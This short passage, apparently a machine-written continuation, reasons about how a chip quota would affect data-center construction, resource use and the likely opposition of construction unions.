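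A chip quota would let crews finish their current buildings, and empty halls would use little water or power. But few developers would start buildings they could not fill, so construction unions would probably oppose a strict quota too.
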